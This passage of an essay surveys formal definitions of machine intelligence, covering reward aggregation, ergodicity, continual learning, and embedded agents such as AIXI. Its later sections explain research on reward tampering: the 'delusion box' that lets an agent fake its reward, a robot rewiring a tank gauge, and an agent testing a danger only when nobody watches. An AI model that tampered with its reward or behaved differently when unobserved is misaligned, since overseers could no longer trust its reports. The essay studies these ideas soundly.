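Legg and Hutter use two imaginary agents to show why it matters how rewards are added up. A fast agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step. An explorer spends 80 steps trying things out, with an average reward of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the fast agent has about 90 and the explorer has 80 × 0.2 + 20 = 36. The explorer catches up at step 640, so it is ahead at step 1,000.

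| Way of adding up | Fast agent | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Total after 100 steps | 90 | 36 |
| Total after 1,000 steps | 900 | 936 |
| Weighted average, discount factor 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Weighted average, weights of 1/i² | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Long-run average | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A discount factor of 0.95 favours the fast agent however long the two agents live, because the first 80 steps carry over 98 per cent of the weight. The explorer wins only if the factor is above about 0.9983, which corresponds to looking roughly 600 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter reject every fixed factor because, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The factor also has to change whenever the length of a step changes.

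Legg and Hutter then consider dividing the reward at step i by i². With these weights, an agent looks further ahead as it gets older. At step t, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so a 20-year-old would care as much about the next 20 years as about all the time after them. They find this appealing because people, they suggest, rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. But the weights suit planning in the middle of a life better than scoring the whole of it. In a score for the whole life, the first step has 61 per cent of the weight and the first ten have 94 per cent, when the agent has had little chance to learn anything.

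The long-run average has the opposite bias. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives it as one possible measure of performance. It favours the explorer because a beginning of any finite length doesn't affect the result. For the same reason, an agent that wastes a billion steps before it starts getting 1.0 does as well as the explorer.

Legg and Hutter settled on capping the total reward at 1, which allows the timing of rewards to vary between environments. One environment can give the full reward immediately and another only after a million steps, so an agent needs patience in some environments and speed in others.

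The cap of 1 on total reward excludes every environment that offers a steady reward forever, since even 0.001 per step would exceed it after 1,000 steps. This excludes the environment of the fast agent and the explorer, as well as an endless Two Coins Game unless its rewards shrink. The cap also rules out a high long-run average reward as the goal, because with a total of at most 1, that average tends to zero for every agent.

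A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, objects that the cap "does not reflect reality". A commenter replies that without it one might have to compare infinite totals. Legg and Hutter answer that reward for particular agents is not a feature of the universe anyway. They say a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and gives out rewards, and the cap would apply only to that system. They add that discounting is a simple way to enforce the cap. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it moves the choice of discount from the formula into the individual environments.

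### Average and typical histories

An average over possible histories can be very different from what usually happens. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, depending on a fair coin toss. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

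After 100 rounds, the average wealth is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The typical player wins 50 rounds, loses 50 and keeps 0.9⁵⁰ of the stake, or about half a per cent. About 14 per cent of players win the 56 or more rounds needed to come out ahead, and a few very large fortunes among them account for the high average.

A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the quantity's average over time in one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Wealth in this gamble is non-ergodic because its average over all possible histories grows, while in almost every individual history it declines.

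The problem here comes from using money as the reward. An expected total can reflect a wish to avoid ruin as long as the reward does. If the reward is the player's final wealth, an agent that plays all 100 rounds has an expected score 131 times that of one that refuses, although most such players are ruined. Shrinking all the rewards to fit under the cap doesn't change that ratio. If the reward is instead 1 for finishing with at least the original stake and 0 otherwise, refusing earns 1 and playing earns about 0.14 on average.

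Non-ergodicity makes testing harder. One long run is enough to estimate how well a policy does in an ergodic environment, but in the gamble the result of one run depends mostly on the player's luck, so a tester needs many fresh starts.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, even if that choice sometimes fails.

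The gun is an example of a trap, a situation the agent can't escape after a single mistake. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one environment, the left door leads to a total reward of 1 and the right door to 0, and in another the rewards are swapped. An agent that always goes left gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and one that tosses a coin expects 0.5 in each. No policy averages more than 0.5 across the two. If the doors didn't lock, the agent could try one, see the result and switch, so a wrong guess would lose it very little.

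Guarantees that an agent will learn to do well therefore usually assume that it can recover from its mistakes. According to Legg and Hutter, AIXI's performance becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. Their examples include ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no part of the environment is ever permanently closed to the agent. But the set of all computable environments contains both versions of the locking doors, so no agent, including AIXI, can be safe in all of them.

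Υ can still compare agents, because they all face the same traps, and two opposite traps with equal weights cancel out. But the weights may differ. If the reference machine has a shorter program for the environment that rewards going left, an agent that happens to prefer left gains an advantage without being more intelligent. An agent that starts from nothing lacks the help that animals and people have in avoiding some traps. Animals inherit fears through natural selection, because earlier animals without those fears were more likely to die, and people also warn one another.

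### Whether a machine can learn from samples of human life

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated their argument, based on non-ergodicity, that no machine will ever have general intelligence at the human level. They call people, societies and the weather complex systems, whose parts and interactions keep changing. Machine learning adjusts a model until its average error on a sample of data is small. The error is likely to stay small on later data only if those data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case occur with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample of human behaviour is representative, because complex systems are non-ergodic. Yet people respond adequately to such systems without any preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability.

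They accept that computers would be powerful enough to simulate a complex system if someone knew its equations and starting state, but they think nobody can obtain these. For a brain, this would require knowing the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and the surroundings the brain interacts with.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that success is impossible because it isn't guaranteed. A model may keep working after the distribution changes, even if no theorem guarantees it. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Anyone who watches enough rounds can estimate the two factors and the odds, and work out that playing repeatedly leads to ruin. Landgrebe and Smith grant that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they don't think can be modelled as regular. Their conclusion therefore depends on that claim about complex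 systems, which doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, made a related criticism of the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out the full argument. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues that they show only that no known mathematical method can model complex systems completely, not that no method ever could. They offer nothing comparable to the logical proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and they rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

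Rapaport also objects that a model doesn't have to be perfect. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of the gas, and the extra detail would only get in the way. Similarly, a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who also make mistakes. Another critic doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. People's best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If such models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either.

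The same critic distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same kind. Forecasters may not be able to predict exactly when and where a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate how hurricanes behave in general. Similarly, building an intelligent machine doesn't require an exact copy of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith say in their 2026 essay that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. That is true, but people can't reliably predict this either.

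The argument has little force against Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't assume a fixed distribution. An environment's probabilities may change at every step and never return to earlier values. The definition does require that some program can calculate them, but Landgrebe and Smith deny only that anyone could find such a program for a complex system, not that one exists. If they were right about machines, machines would score badly in environments that keep changing, a result the formula could express unaltered.

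Their view also led Landgrebe and Smith to predict in 2021 that machine learning could not produce a system that holds real conversations, because recorded conversations are never representative. They expected any such system to soon fail in a way that showed it couldn't meet basic human expectations. They also remarked that chatbots of the time still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight.

Language models trained on recorded text now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and agents that operate a web browser can make bookings. They still make mistakes that a person wouldn't, but they work well enough for people to use them every day. They can also complete long tasks, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing quickly.

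Landgrebe and Smith respond to evidence of this kind by arguing that benchmark scores are unreliable. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a widely used programming benchmark, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. This is a good reason to distrust that benchmark, but it doesn't explain how the models can hold conversations. Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis. The success of language models doesn't refute it either, since the thesis is about full human-level intelligence. But that success does count against their reason for the thesis, because models trained on a sample that is unrepresentative in their sense can do a task they had said machines couldn't do.

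### Learning that never stops

Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning as the kind of problem in which the best agents never stop learning. A program that has mastered Go can stop learning because the game stays the same, but an agent in a changing world may need to keep learning indefinitely.

To make this precise, they choose a set of basic strategies, such as all possible settings of one neural network. They show that any agent can be described as switching between the strategies in some such set. An agent has stopped learning if it eventually keeps to one strategy forever, and is a continual learner if it never does.

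Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves around a grid whose walls and rewards occasionally change. The grid has ten versions, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch at each step, and the agent can't see which version it is in. They compared two forms of Q-learning. One always gave new experience the same influence on its estimates, while the other gradually reduced that influence to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning had the higher average reward, which they call unsurprising.

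Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on which strategies are chosen as the basic ones. Suppose an agent follows a single rule: work out from recent rewards which grid is active, then take the best route for it. If that rule is itself a basic strategy, the agent never switches strategies and so counts as having stopped learning, although its behaviour is the same. Abel and colleagues reply that limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice in practice.

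Legg and Hutter allow policies that use the whole history, so in their framework even AIXI is one fixed policy, however much it learns. Their formula therefore doesn't represent continual learning separately, though this isn't an error. The distinction between continual learning and following a fixed policy matters for agents too small to store a good response to every possible history.

Real learning systems are limited in this way, and many get worse at learning over time. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the networks had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88 per cent correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. They had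 lost the ability to learn something new, which is different from forgetting what they had already learned.

Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard method that developers also use to train language models. The researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its neural network had become inactive.

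Their remedy is to keep resetting a tiny proportion of the network's least-used units to random values. With this change and a slight penalty on large connection weights, the robot largely kept its ability to learn. The experiment still used episodes of up to 1,000 steps, each from a standard starting position, so it tested continued learning but not a life without restarts. The result is also evidence about a common training method more than about reward, because networks that learned from labelled pictures had the same problem. Developers of large language models avoid this problem by fixing the connection weights before release.

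### Judging an agent by the situations it reaches

Bowling and Elelimy want researchers to give up four habits that support one another: assuming that the world is a Markov decision process, looking for a single best policy, judging agents by the expected sum of rewards, and testing them in episodes. They keep the reward itself, and even the conditions under which a single Markov reward can express a goal, but they replace the standard of success.

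Their alternative, hindsight rationality, starts from the situations that the agent actually reaches. At each step t, with history hₜ, one compares the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on with what it could expect if it changed its behaviour in some systematic way, for example by following one fixed policy π. The average regret over T steps is

(1/T) × Σ [reward expected from hₜ with π − reward expected from hₜ without the change].

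An agent is hindsight rational if this average approaches zero or falls below it for every change under consideration. The comparison doesn't require a reset, because it takes the agent's actual past as given. If the agent's choices are random enough, its own experience can also be used to estimate the effect of a change.

The locking doors show how this standard differs from a total of reward. An agent that picks the wrong door has a large regret at the first step. After that, no change in its behaviour could earn it any reward, so its regret at every later step is zero and its average regret shrinks towards zero. The standard doesn't penalise the agent for a mistake it couldn't have foreseen, which seems fair. But an agent behind the wrong door and one collecting reward behind the right door can both be perfectly rational by this standard.

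Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure doesn't rank agents. Two agents in the same environment soon face different situations, so their regrets aren't directly comparable. Bowling and Elelimy suggest that a partial ordering may be possible, and that public rankings may still have to use expected discounted reward. Hindsight rationality is therefore a good check of whether an agent is adapting to its circumstances, but it can't replace a definition meant for judging which of two agents is more intelligent.

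### Trials and time in mice

Psychologists and neuroscientists also divide activity into trials, and in the usual theories an animal learns a little from each one. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received a drop of sugar water. In an hour of training each day, one group had 50 trials with 60 seconds between them, and the other had 6 trials with 600 seconds between them. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick between the tone and the drop.

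The mice with long waits between trials learned after an average of 8.8 trials and the others after 94, so both groups needed roughly an hour and a half of training. If each trial had taught the mice the same amount, the long-wait group would have needed about ten times as much training time. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials in the long-wait group and 36 in the other. Mice that waited 30 seconds between trials needed 176 trials to learn, while those that waited 300 seconds needed 16.7. Burke and colleagues also found that with electric shocks instead of sugar water, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of trials needed to a third.

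They conclude that the amount an animal learns from a reward is proportional to the time since the previous one. They propose that a reward makes the animal look back for what came before it. Standard models instead update a prediction after each trial, and nothing in them ties the rate of updating to the time between trials. The result is evidence against dividing an animal's experience into trials, but not against dividing it into steps, because both groups learned after about the same number of one-second steps. The mice got the sugar water whether or not they licked, so the experiment tests how animals learn to predict rewards and does not test whether they act to maximise them.

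## Agents that are part of the world they act in

A mouse that eats poison can damage the brain it used to choose the food. Nothing like this can happen to an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework, because the environment can't alter the agent's policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player.

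The framework treats the agent's body as part of the environment, so it can represent a robot that breaks its arm. After the accident, the same commands have different results. But the framework can't represent damage to the computer that picks the commands. It also assumes that this computer uses none of the world's time or memory, however much it calculates. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call an agent of this kind immortal.

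### The anvil

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted, in a passage quoted in *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Suppose that engineers install a close approximation of AIXI on a computer inside a robot, and that the robot is holding an anvil above the computer's case. For each possible action a, it calculates

Q(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [r + max Q(h′, a′)],

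where h is the history, the sum runs over every possible perception e, r is the reward that comes with e, h′ is the history with a and e added, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

AIXI evaluates letting go with the probabilities P, which come from its hypotheses. These are programs that read actions and print perceptions. After AIXI lets go, one program might print a picture of the lab as usual, and another a black picture with no reward, repeated forever. Whatever the perception is, the formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step by making the same calculation with its memory intact. Because the hypotheses describe only perceptions, AIXI can expect its rewards to stop, but it cannot represent the possibility that its computer is crushed and stops calculating.

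Whether the robot lets go depends on what it expects to perceive afterwards. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that it has little reason to expect to perceive nothing. A program that prints lab pictures until an anvil falls and then prints nothing needs an extra rule for an event that has never happened. If the rule takes 20 bits, that program has about a millionth of the weight of one that keeps printing lab pictures. Bensinger also considers the reply that a good predictor that sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then zeros forever. But the experiences before an accident rarely follow a pattern that predicts it.

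A commenter on the essay objected that a hypothesis can model the whole universe, including states without the agent. If the anvil also crushes the camera, such a model might predict the black picture from the laws of physics, without a special rule. The problem is clearer if the anvil destroys the computer but leaves the camera and arms intact. In all of AIXI's models, the commands come from outside the modeled universe and the computer is just another object in the room, so AIXI would predict that it will go on seeing and moving.

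### Death as an end to perceptions

When some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing perceptions, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as its chance of dying. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

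As a result, whether the agent avoids death depends on where zero falls on its reward scale. Suppose it can expect ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and the agent prefers to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change the agent's choices if its perceptions never stopped.

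Martin and colleagues also found that each danger AIXI survives makes it more confident that it will survive in future. Suppose that one hypothesis gives a 1 per cent chance of death at each step and another gives none, and that they otherwise agree and start with equal weight. After 100 steps, the odds on the dangerous hypothesis have fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 to 1, and after 500 steps to less than 0.01 to 1. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. However, if the agent always stays away from a cliff, it never gets evidence against the belief that jumping would kill it.

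AIXI can represent its own death in the sense of an end to its perceptions, but it can't derive that end from the fact that it runs on a particular machine in the room.

### Learning to be careful

Engineers might instead teach the robot to be cautious. In Bensinger's version of this reply, they lower its reward whenever it lifts the anvil or goes near a volcano, and they expose its hardware to small, safe changes, such as a magnet that slows its right arm. AIXI is extremely good at generalising from examples, so after learning about eight dangers it should recognise a ninth.

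Bensinger sees several limits to this approach. Some dangers give no warning, and a robot that rescues climbers can't simply keep away from cliffs. The robot also learns to avoid what its trainers punish, which may not include a danger they overlooked. Small punishments near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information might jump to find out. It may also notice that it is punished only when someone is near the button, and test the edge when nobody is there.

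People have some of these problems too. The commenter who objected that hypotheses can model the whole universe also wrote that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed their children without constant supervision. Bensinger agreed that an agent needs plenty of experience as well as the right kind of hypotheses. But people can learn things from others that AIXI can't. Someone who sees a falling rock kill a stranger concludes that falling rocks can kill anyone, including them. AIXI could predict the stranger's death just as well, but it has no reason to infer that it is vulnerable too.

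A fairly small change to AIXI might help. Suppose an electrode makes the robot go left when its calculation chose right. Standard AIXI finds "left" in its history and treats it as its own choice, so it has no discrepancy to explain. A modified version could ignore the recorded action, recompute what it would have chosen, and compare this with what its camera shows. It would then find that its commands fail whenever the electrode is on. It would still need protection while it learned, but after enough harmless tests of this kind it could infer that its commands would fail forever if its computer were crushed, which would give it a reason to put the anvil down.

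The anvil is a smaller problem for Legg and Hutter's definition than for AIXI as a design. Many of their environments contain traps in which a single mistake ends all reward, so the score does measure caution about irreversible loss. But the definition scores a policy, which no event can damage, so it doesn't measure how well a physical agent protects the machinery that carries out its policy. Animals use much of their intelligence for this kind of protection.

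### Taking control of the reward

A physical agent's reward also has to arrive through something physical, such as a cable or a button that someone presses, and the agent may be able to take control of it. Ring and Orseau (2011) represent this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts. One goes to the world, and the other is a program that the box runs to change the next perception before it reaches the agent.

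For an agent that maximises reward, the best program for the box makes every reward 1. Suppose the agent gives probability P to the box existing. Using the box then gives an average reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where r is the average honest reward if the box exists, and 1 is the most the agent could get if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r). If the honest reward averages 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it exists.

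Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. If an agent is designed to reach a goal as soon as possible and recognises the goal by what it perceives, it can fake those perceptions. An agent designed to predict its perceptions correctly can feed itself an easy sequence. They argue that an agent designed to seek knowledge would not use the box, because it learns nothing from signals it has written itself. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they don't fully prove all of them.

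In the next version of the setup, the world can read and rewrite the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. Under simplifying assumptions, the best reward maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The task the designer meant to reward no longer affects its behaviour.

Faking reward with a delusion box counts as success under Legg and Hutter's score, because a world with such a box is a computable environment like any other, and a policy's value is the reward that reaches the agent, faked or not. Taking control of a reward signal may require great skill, so a high score isn't absurd. But Legg and Hutter introduced reward as a way to tell an agent its goal, and here the agent collects the reward without achieving the goal.

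In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining an agent's success by the state of the world. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, given everything it has done and perceived. It then calculates utility from the states of that model instead of from its perceptions. Hibbard compares the agent to a dog owner who wants the dogs to be happy and believes they are resting in the kitchen, out of sight. A film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy the owner, who knows that films are make-believe.

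Suppose a robot's job is to keep a water tank full. It can run the pump, which fills the tank nine times out of ten, or rewire the gauge so that it always shows "full". If the reward is 1 when the gauge shows "full" and 0 otherwise, running the pump gives an average reward of 0.9 and rewiring gives 1. If utility instead depends on whether the tank is full according to the robot's model of the world, running the pump still gives 0.9, but rewiring gives 0, because the model includes the tampering and so predicts that the tank won't be full.

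This requires the designer to describe a tank well enough for the robot to find one in a model it hasn't learned yet. Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments, and supports it with two examples instead of a general proof. The method therefore can't replace reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, which covers every computable environment, including many that contain nothing a designer could describe in advance. Some utilities defined over the world also fail to prevent self-deception. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility equal to whatever the reward signal shows. Because the signal is part of the world, an agent can get the highest possible utility by faking it.

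### A program that the world runs

Orseau and Ring went further and removed the separation between agent and world. In their first version, the world stores the agent's program and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the world returns the program the agent will have, which may be different. A machine outside the world, with unlimited computing power, still runs the program in this version, but in their final version the world runs it.

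The designer then makes only one choice, an initial program π₁ of at most a fixed number of bits. This limit stands for the longest program that people are prepared to write. After that, the contents of the agent's part of the world change from step to step as the world's laws dictate, and the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is what the agent's part of the world contains at step t, ρ is the probability of those contents given what came before, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

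Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to detect and avoid them.

This version keeps the steps and the weighted sum over time. It drops the separation between actions and perceptions, because the agent and the world write to the same cells. It also replaces the reward with a utility that the agent may never receive or represent. Thinking time now matters automatically, because a slow program is still calculating when the glider arrives. The boundary between the agent and the world may blur or vanish after the first step, so it is unclear what counts as the agent.

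Intelligence becomes the value of an initial program under one utility function and one set of beliefs about the world. Each of Legg and Hutter's environments has its own rewards, so their score covers many goals. Here someone has to choose the goal, and the choice matters a great deal. In the Game of Life, for example, a block of four live cells stays the same forever if nothing hits it. An agent whose heart is such a block would then get the maximum score without doing anything.

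Letting the world read the agent's program also makes a universal ranking harder. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, some world recognises its program and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent 1. Two programs that behave identically could then get different scores, which conflicts with Legg and Hutter's principle that only performance matters. Wyeth and Hutter say that the approach seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring say it is arguably a step backward for narrow AI, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

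An agent that treats its future selves as ordinary parts of the world also has trouble trusting them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed this in a model based on formal logic, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014). With a naive form of trust, the agent can put off an important task forever, since it can always leave the task to a later self that reasons the same way. Orseau and Ring avoid the question by selecting the program with the highest value, however it deals with its later selves.

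### Agents that model each other

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. AIXItl, a computable version, has a similar problem. It considers only programs up to a length l that run for at most a time t per step. Trying them all takes roughly t × 2ˡ, so with l = 20 the agent needs about a million times longer than any program it can consider. Two AIXItl agents can meet, but neither can have an exact model of the other.

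The guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions will become accurate usually requires the learner to give the truth some positive probability at the start. Game theorists call this having a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when the truth includes another learner.

Suppose two players repeatedly show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match while Bob wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other shows the same side every time. Bob's best policy is to watch Ann's first move and then always show the opposite. Ann never considered that policy, so suppose we add it to her list of policies Bob might use. Her best policy may now be to show heads once and tails from then on, which isn't on Bob's list. Adding it there changes Bob's best policy again. The players need a list that already contains the best policies of players who use that same list.

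*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs such a list with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers queries about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if that program uses the oracle. Normally this leads to contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. The reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If a program queries whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0 and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program therefore prints 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

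Leike and colleagues let AIXI consider every world that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Such a program can also compute the best policy for this set of worlds, so the set includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution to a very wide range of games and uses the same method to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

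Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A program can approximate one of these oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. In their view, the serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. There is also more than one reflective oracle and no obvious way to choose between them, just as there is no obvious choice of reference machine for Legg and Hutter's score.

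### "Embedded Agency" and computational dualism

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of good reasoning for agents inside their environment. One is that such an environment isn't a function that takes an action and returns a result. AIXI can feed each possible action into its model and compare the outcomes. But a robot that knows its own program may be able to work out that it will turn left. It is then unclear what would happen "if it turned right", since only a robot with a different program would do that.

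This is a problem for the agent's reasoning more than for someone measuring its intelligence. An experimenter can install different programs in the same robot and record how well each one does, which is all that Legg and Hutter's formula requires.

Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an embedded agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world. AIXI, by contrast, is larger than all of its environments and simulates each in full. Lastly, an embedded agent has to think of itself as a physical system whose parts can be modified and work against one another. Legg and Hutter's policy has no parts, so it can't conflict with itself.

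*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) objects to the idea of intelligent software. Descartes held that an immaterial mind controls the body, and Bennett sees the same mistake in theories that treat a program as a mind and the hardware as its body. Bennett argues that what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software alone are not objective. Bennett instead describes an agent as part of its environment from the start, and treats intelligence as the ability to generalise and adapt.

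This fits Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI can do almost as badly as possible with a different reference machine. The same point is a weaker objection to scoring agents by results, because an observer can record the behaviour of a whole robot, hardware included, without dividing it into a mind and a body. Someone still has to decide which tasks the robot should face, and treating the agent as part of its environment doesn't settle that.

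### Agents that predict their own actions

Several recent proposals keep most of AIXI but have the agent predict its own actions as well as its perceptions. The simplest, which Wyeth and Hutter call "joint AIXI", looks for programs that could have produced the whole history of both. They found that even when each perception just repeats the last action, some sequences of actions keep joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably sure of the pattern. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the problem in any environment without chance events. The failure also requires a specially constructed sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take those actions.

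Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea into a full theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers models of whole universes, each describing both the agent, including how it learns, and everything around it. The agent's own actions can then be evidence about the rest of the universe. This matters most when other agents resemble it, as copies of one AI model do.

Suppose that two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other copy does. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the other copy will make the same choice as it does with probability p. The expected reward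 is then 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p for defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. If both copies are certain that they will make the same choice, they both cooperate and get 3 each instead of 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with those who think agents should consider what their actions are evidence of. They also show that belief in similar agents follows from Occam's razor, because a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

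Legg and Hutter's formula can't include this game as a single environment, because it places every agent in the same environments, and a world that contains a copy of the agent is different for each agent. An agent that defects against a fixed, cooperative program gets a reward of 5, and the formula has no term for the reward it would lose by defecting against a copy of itself.

Meulemans and colleagues also need a grain of truth, which they provide with a predictor that can model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that their agents come close to a state in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. The theory drops the assumption that the policy is separate from the world, so a universe could also include an anvil that changes what the agent does next.

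As in the original framework, the agent picks from a finite list of actions, takes turns with the rest of the universe and maximises a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1. The version that considers all computable universes is still an ideal that no real computer could run. The agent's reward still arrives as part of each perception, so a delusion box would work on it as well as on AIXI.

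## Activity whose goals are not given in advance

Even agents that model themselves as part of their world, like those of Meulemans and colleagues, pursue a reward whose source never changes. Some activities have no such fixed standard. For example, two friends may be joking about a holiday when one mentions a hospital appointment. A good reply is now a patient question instead of a funny story, and neither friend could have stated that standard when the conversation began.

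Activity is open-ended if its goals and standards arise or change as it goes on. Activity can be long or varied without being open-ended. A program might play a million games of Go, or dozens of different Atari games, but each game had a score or a rule for winning before the program started playing. Endless learning isn't enough either, because an agent can keep learning forever, as in continual reinforcement learning, and still pursue the same reward.

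### Activities that aim at completion

Aristotle observed in the *Metaphysics* that someone who is seeing something has already seen it, while someone who is building a house has not yet built it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *Midlife* (2017), calls activities "telic" if they aim at an end state that completes them and "atelic" if they don't. Walking home is telic, because it is over when the walker gets home. Going for a walk is atelic, because the walker can stop at any time but never completes it. Aristotle classed walking with house-building because he thought of it as going from one place to another. The label therefore depends on how one describes the activity.

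Whether an activity is telic, meaning that it aims at completion, is separate from whether its standard of success exists beforehand. Reward-based definitions can suit some atelic activities. A walk for exercise, for example, is easy to reward with a small amount for each minute on foot, much as Sutton and Barto's designer gives +1 for each step on which the pole stays up. A novelist aims at a finished book but often finds out only while writing what the book is about, and therefore what would make it good.

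| | Standard fixed beforehand | Standard arises or changes on the way |
|---|---|---|
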